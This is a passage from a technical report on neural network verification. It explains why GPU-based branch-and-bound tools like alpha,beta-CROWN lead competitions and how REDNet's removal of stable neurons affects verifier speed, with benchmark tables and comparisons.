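The same weakness would affect abstraction methods. The 28 wrong UNSAT answers that Marabou gave in the CLEVEREST experiments would have earned full points in the competition, because the original properties held. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal.

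### Why the leaders are fast

According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools with the best results compute linear bounds on a GPU and combine them with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also tightens its linear relaxations with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of values. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) already lists the same core techniques, so the basic design hasn't changed much in two years.

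The GPU helps because it can process branches of the search in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports tens of thousands of branches at once. Many of them need only coarse bounds because each covers a small part of the original problem.

The CEGAR loop is harder to run in parallel because each round must wait for the previous one to produce a spurious counterexample, and each refinement gives the backend a different network. A GPU can speed up the work within a round, but it can't run the rounds at the same time. Relying on a GPU doesn't guarantee a high ranking, though. NNV did nearly all its work on CPUs and came fifth, ahead of several tools that rely on GPUs.

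### α,β-CROWN with and without a smaller network

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) directly tests whether shrinking a network helps such a tool. Its program, REDNet, removes only *stable* neurons, which are always active or always inactive for the inputs in the query. The smaller network gives the same output as the original on those inputs, so there are no spurious counterexamples and no refinement is needed.

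REDNet deletes the always-inactive neurons and combines the always-active ones, which are linear. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x + 2),  b = ReLU(3 − x),  c = ReLU(2x + 4).

All three neurons are always active. Suppose the next layer uses a − b + c, which equals 4x + 3 and can be negative. REDNet adds 1 to keep it non-negative, replaces the three neurons with m = ReLU(4x + 4), and subtracts the 1 in the next layer. In general, REDNet replaces the always-active neurons in a layer with as many neurons as the next layer has. It works backwards from the output layer, which is usually small, so each layer it reaches has a small layer after it.

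Zhong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with and without this step on 12 networks and 359 robustness queries, after removing queries with known violations. The limit was 300 seconds. Four of the networks show the range of results:

| Network | ReLUs, original | ReLUs, reduced | Average time, original | Average time, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
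| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 s | 11.8 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

(CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, and a residual network has connections that skip layers.)

Across all 12 networks, the reduced versions were 10.6 times smaller on average, but α,β-CROWN ran only 1.52 times as fast on them. Even on a network made 40 times smaller, α,β-CROWN ran only 2.5 times as fast. With the reduced networks, it also solved 11 more queries, cutting timeouts from 24 to 13.

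One reason is that a verifier never splits stable neurons. Removing them makes each branch quicker to bound but leaves the unstable neurons that cause the branching. Zhong and colleagues add that α,β-CROWN passes constraints on the outputs back through the network, and the number of these constraints doesn't depend on the number of hidden neurons. Their program also turns convolution layers into fully connected ones, which can be slower to compute.

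A slower backend can gain much more from the same reduction. On the large convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that runs on CPUs, became 4.7 times as fast, while α,β-CROWN became 1.7 times as fast. PRIMA's method for computing bounds takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width, so narrowing the layers saves a lot of time. Gains measured with Marabou may also shrink with a faster backend, though this experiment didn't include Marabou.

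The choice of baseline can also distort counts of solved queries. With REDNet, VeriNet solved 102 queries instead of 81, an increase of 25.9%. But 18 of the 21 extra queries came from two networks that VeriNet couldn't load in their original form, and the other three came from the remaining six networks.

Over-approximation could also remove unstable neurons and so reduce branching. The REDNet experiments don't include it, but the ARVerifier experiments do, in which merging neurons let α,β-CROWN solve seven more queries. On MNIST networks with six layers of 256 neurons, ARVerifier's merging cut the neurons from 1,536 to 1,484, while REDNet's exact reduction cut them to 992 on a network of the same shape. The queries may differ in how much each pixel can change, but exact reduction seems to be the better first step for such networks, since it removes more neurons and loses no accuracy.

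A fair test of merging would therefore remove the stable neurons first and use a current version of α,β-CROWN. Zhong and colleagues note that their reduced networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so other reduction methods can work on them. No one appears to have tested this combination.

Researchers already use α,β-CROWN as the baseline for other improvements. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a step to α,β-CROWN's branch and bound that probes neurons in advance and records what their phases imply for other neurons. On four benchmarks with convolutional networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, this solved more UNSAT instances and lowered the average time on every benchmark. The step took 0.2% to 6% of the total time.
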